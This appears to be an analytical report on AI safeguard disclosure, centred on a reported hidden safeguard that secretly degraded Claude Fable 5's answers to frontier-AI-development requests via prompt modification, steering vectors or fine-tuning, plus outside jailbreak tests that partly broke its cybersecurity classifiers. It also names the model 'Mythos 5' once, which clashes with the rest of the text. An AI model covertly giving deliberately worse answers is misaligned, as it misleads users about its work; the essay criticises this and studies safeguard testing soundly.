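The 319-page system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 described a safeguard that, unlike the fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, users wouldn't see. It applied to requests for help with building frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips, spreading training over many machines, or setting up pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. The original passage, quoted by Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, names three methods:

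- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a company could switch on for flagged requests and leave off for others.

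Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not give the share of individual users affected. Some customers could have a large share of their answers weakened. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for at most 0.1% of all requests, and the safeguard would weaken about 30% or more of their answers. If they each sent ten times the average, it would weaken about 3% or more.

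#### The criticism and the reversal

The reaction was immediate and included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage" and thought they strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

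Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic can use its best model for frontier AI research and others can't, AI still advances and power becomes more concentrated. He would rather have the leading lab agree not to use its own model for this work.

On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

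The card's changelog records the change, but the revised description of the safeguard leaves out the three methods and the 0.03% estimate. Finding out exactly what Anthropic first announced requires an old copy of the card or quotations from it. The revised card keeps one detail about the hidden version, in a section on the model's welfare. Early prototypes made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress, but the version Anthropic launched didn't increase those signs.

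Some of the coverage obscured what was wrong with the hidden safeguard. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original passage explicitly ruled out. A silent switch would also have been objectionable, but the user would at least have received the best answer the weaker model could produce, whereas Fable would have given an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

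#### Why hide it?

To explain the restriction itself, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for keeping the safeguard secret. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower and cause fewer false positives, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly.

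Someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until the blocks stop, so a visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin. thezvi accepts this argument but still thinks the decision was a bad mistake.

The argument is weaker for AI engineering than for most subjects, though. A lab that asks Fable for faster training code can run the code and time it. It can also submit problems it has already solved, or compare answers from several accounts. A well-funded competitor, which Anthropic had more reason to worry about, could therefore probably detect the safeguard, while a small company with one unfamiliar problem probably couldn't.

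Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes the small company's position. Ready runs a travel app and trains some of its ranking models. If Claude gave bad advice on one of them, Ready would have no way to know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden rule had been applied. How reasonable that suspicion is depends on who has it. Suppose that 10% of Fable's normal answers are poor anyway, and that every weakened answer is poor:

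| Per 10,000 answers | Average customer | Organisation with 30% of answers weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Poor because of the safeguard | 3 | 3,000 |
| Poor for ordinary reasons | About 1,000 | 700 |
| **Chance that a poor answer is due to the safeguard** | 0.3% | 81% |

The average customer has almost no reason to suspect the safeguard, while the affected organisation should suspect it most of the time. But Anthropic didn't tell customers which group they were in, and its examples of frontier development left people like Ready unsure. Thezvi would prefer a visible fallback even if it happened ten times as often, since users would still get a good answer from Opus and know where it came from. That seems right, because hiding a false positive gives users reason to doubt all their other answers as well as the affected one.

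The reversal didn't settle the complaint about competition. *Behold Mythos!* compares the remaining restriction to Microsoft forbidding people from using Windows to write competing programs. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop this category of block entirely.

### Billing as evidence of error

Anthropic doesn't publish a false-positive rate for each of Fable's classifiers, but its prices contain a clue. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, as of September 2026 it charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything:

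| Category of block | Charged |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms, or no named category | No |

The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic applies it only in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", to avoid billing many people for its own mistakes. So cybersecurity presumably still had too many false positives in September, even though Anthropic had just announced about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool.

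The clue is less precise than it looks, because a classifier can make few mistakes in total even when a large share of its blocks are wrong. Suppose a classifier for AI development blocks 100 requests a day, half of them by mistake, while one for cybersecurity blocks 10,000, 5% of them by mistake. The first makes 50 mistakes a day and the second makes 500. Charging for the first classifier's blocks would wrongly bill fewer people, even though each of its blocks is ten times as likely to be wrong.

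Anthropic also doesn't count a block as a false positive if the content falls within the classifier's intended scope, so a vaccine researcher could pay for a harmless virology question that was blocked.

In June, Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard would keep false positives low, and after the reversal it warned that users might see more of them. By September, the visible version was on the list of categories with few false positives. Keeping them low without secrecy may have been difficult in June, but it apparently didn't require permanent secrecy. Anthropic could have avoided the episode by waiting, or by accepting more false positives for a few weeks.

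The charge is a weak deterrent. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs $0.004. A public contest to break similar safeguards attracted about 100,000 attempts, which would cost $400 in total at that length. The charge would matter more for very long prompts, whether they come from an attacker or from a biologist who attaches 200,000 tokens of papers, is blocked, and pays $2 for no answer.

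### Outside tests

Government institutes can test safeguards with access that the public doesn't have. Anthropic gave UK AISI the launch version of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, the testers found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to complete several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. Testing was still going on when Anthropic released Fable.

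Anthropic had publicly said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. By that standard, the result is mixed, since protection for single questions failed much sooner but protection for long tasks was still partly holding. UK AISI warned against using the time taken to break the safeguards as a measure of robustness or comparing it with tests of other models, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods.

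Trajectory Labs, a private tester, found a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox using a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. It needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards. Another private tester, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

Anthropic publishes these results in its own system card, and all of them concern harmful content that the classifiers missed. An institute that finds a jailbreak gives the company something specific to fix. No comparable test covers harmless content that the classifiers block, such as a security analyst's ordinary log files, although an outside team with the same access could run one.

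The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores what developers disclose. Its *xAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, goes through xAI's disclosures one indicator at a time. For example, xAI scored 0 on describing which data from its own products it uses in training. The index is a sensible way to reward openness, but its scores don't show whether a classifier works. A company that published a poor recall figure could score better than one that kept an excellent figure private.

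### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they apply safeguards and use outside parties to assess whether the safeguards work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December, the day before the law took effect.

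The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and must involve something like an AI helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This definition covers the classifiers for weapons and some of those for cybersecurity, but not those for self-harm or hate. It also excludes all false positives, since blocking a harmless request doesn't cause a catastrophe.

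Companies may also remove information from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could easily justify removing a classifier's threshold, but would have a harder time justifying removing all mention of the classifier.

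The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists filtering inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. Developers who sign that chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, including its safeguards and their limitations. They publish a summary of this report, with a high-level description of the safeguards, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out anything that would make the safeguards less effective. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only this chapter.

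Neither set of public rules requires a company to publish a classifier's recall, threshold or false-positive rate. The rules therefore do not specifically require OpenAI to report its 80.6% recall for cybersecurity, or xAI to report its 20% miss rate under prompt injection.

### What is worth keeping secret?

Some of these details are much easier to keep secret than others. There is little point in hiding the blocked categories, because an attacker can learn with one question that Fable blocks help with exploits. A hospital or security firm also needs to know the categories before it builds a product on the model.

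Whether to publish the policy text is harder to decide. The exact rules show attackers where the limits are, and UK AISI's testers had OpenAI's rules when they broke the safeguards on GPT-5.6. But users can't tell whether a block was a mistake unless they know what the company meant to block. Anthropic's July list for cybersecurity is a reasonable compromise, since it gives examples of prohibited, ambiguous and harmless work without the detailed rules behind them.

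Developers can keep their thresholds secret without depriving the public of much useful information, because a threshold of 0.7 on one classifier may be stricter than 0.5 on another. It would be more useful to know when a company has changed a threshold, for example whether Anthropic did so when it cut biology fallbacks by 85%.

Publishing recall carries some risk. Attackers could use a low figure for cybersecurity to decide where to concentrate, and a breakdown by jailbreak technique would show them how to get past the classifier. An overall figure for each subject is much less useful to them, and OpenAI has published one without revealing how to evade the monitor. Companies could withhold details of a weakness until they have fixed it.

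The case for secrecy is weakest for false positive rates. An attacker would probably not benefit from learning that a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of questions about microbiology. Privacy rules may prevent people from reading blocked requests to judge which were harmless. But a company could review a sample from users who have agreed to share their data, as OpenAI did for its launch simulation, and publish the rate for each subject.

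Telling users about a block gives attackers the most help, because they immediately learn whether a new wording worked. A company can limit that help by naming only the category and restricting accounts that trigger many blocks. Those measures harm honest users much less than an answer that Anthropic has secretly made worse.

Developers can still share details too sensitive for the public with people able to check them. UK AISI has seen policies and safeguards that ordinary users haven't, and the EU's AI Office receives fuller reports than companies publish. Such access helps find jailbreaks, but it might not have stopped the hidden safeguard on Fable, which was a problem of trust more than of security. Researchers, including Ready and Lambert, objected within hours because Anthropic had described the safeguard in a public document, and they wouldn't have known about it if the description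 had gone only to a regulator.
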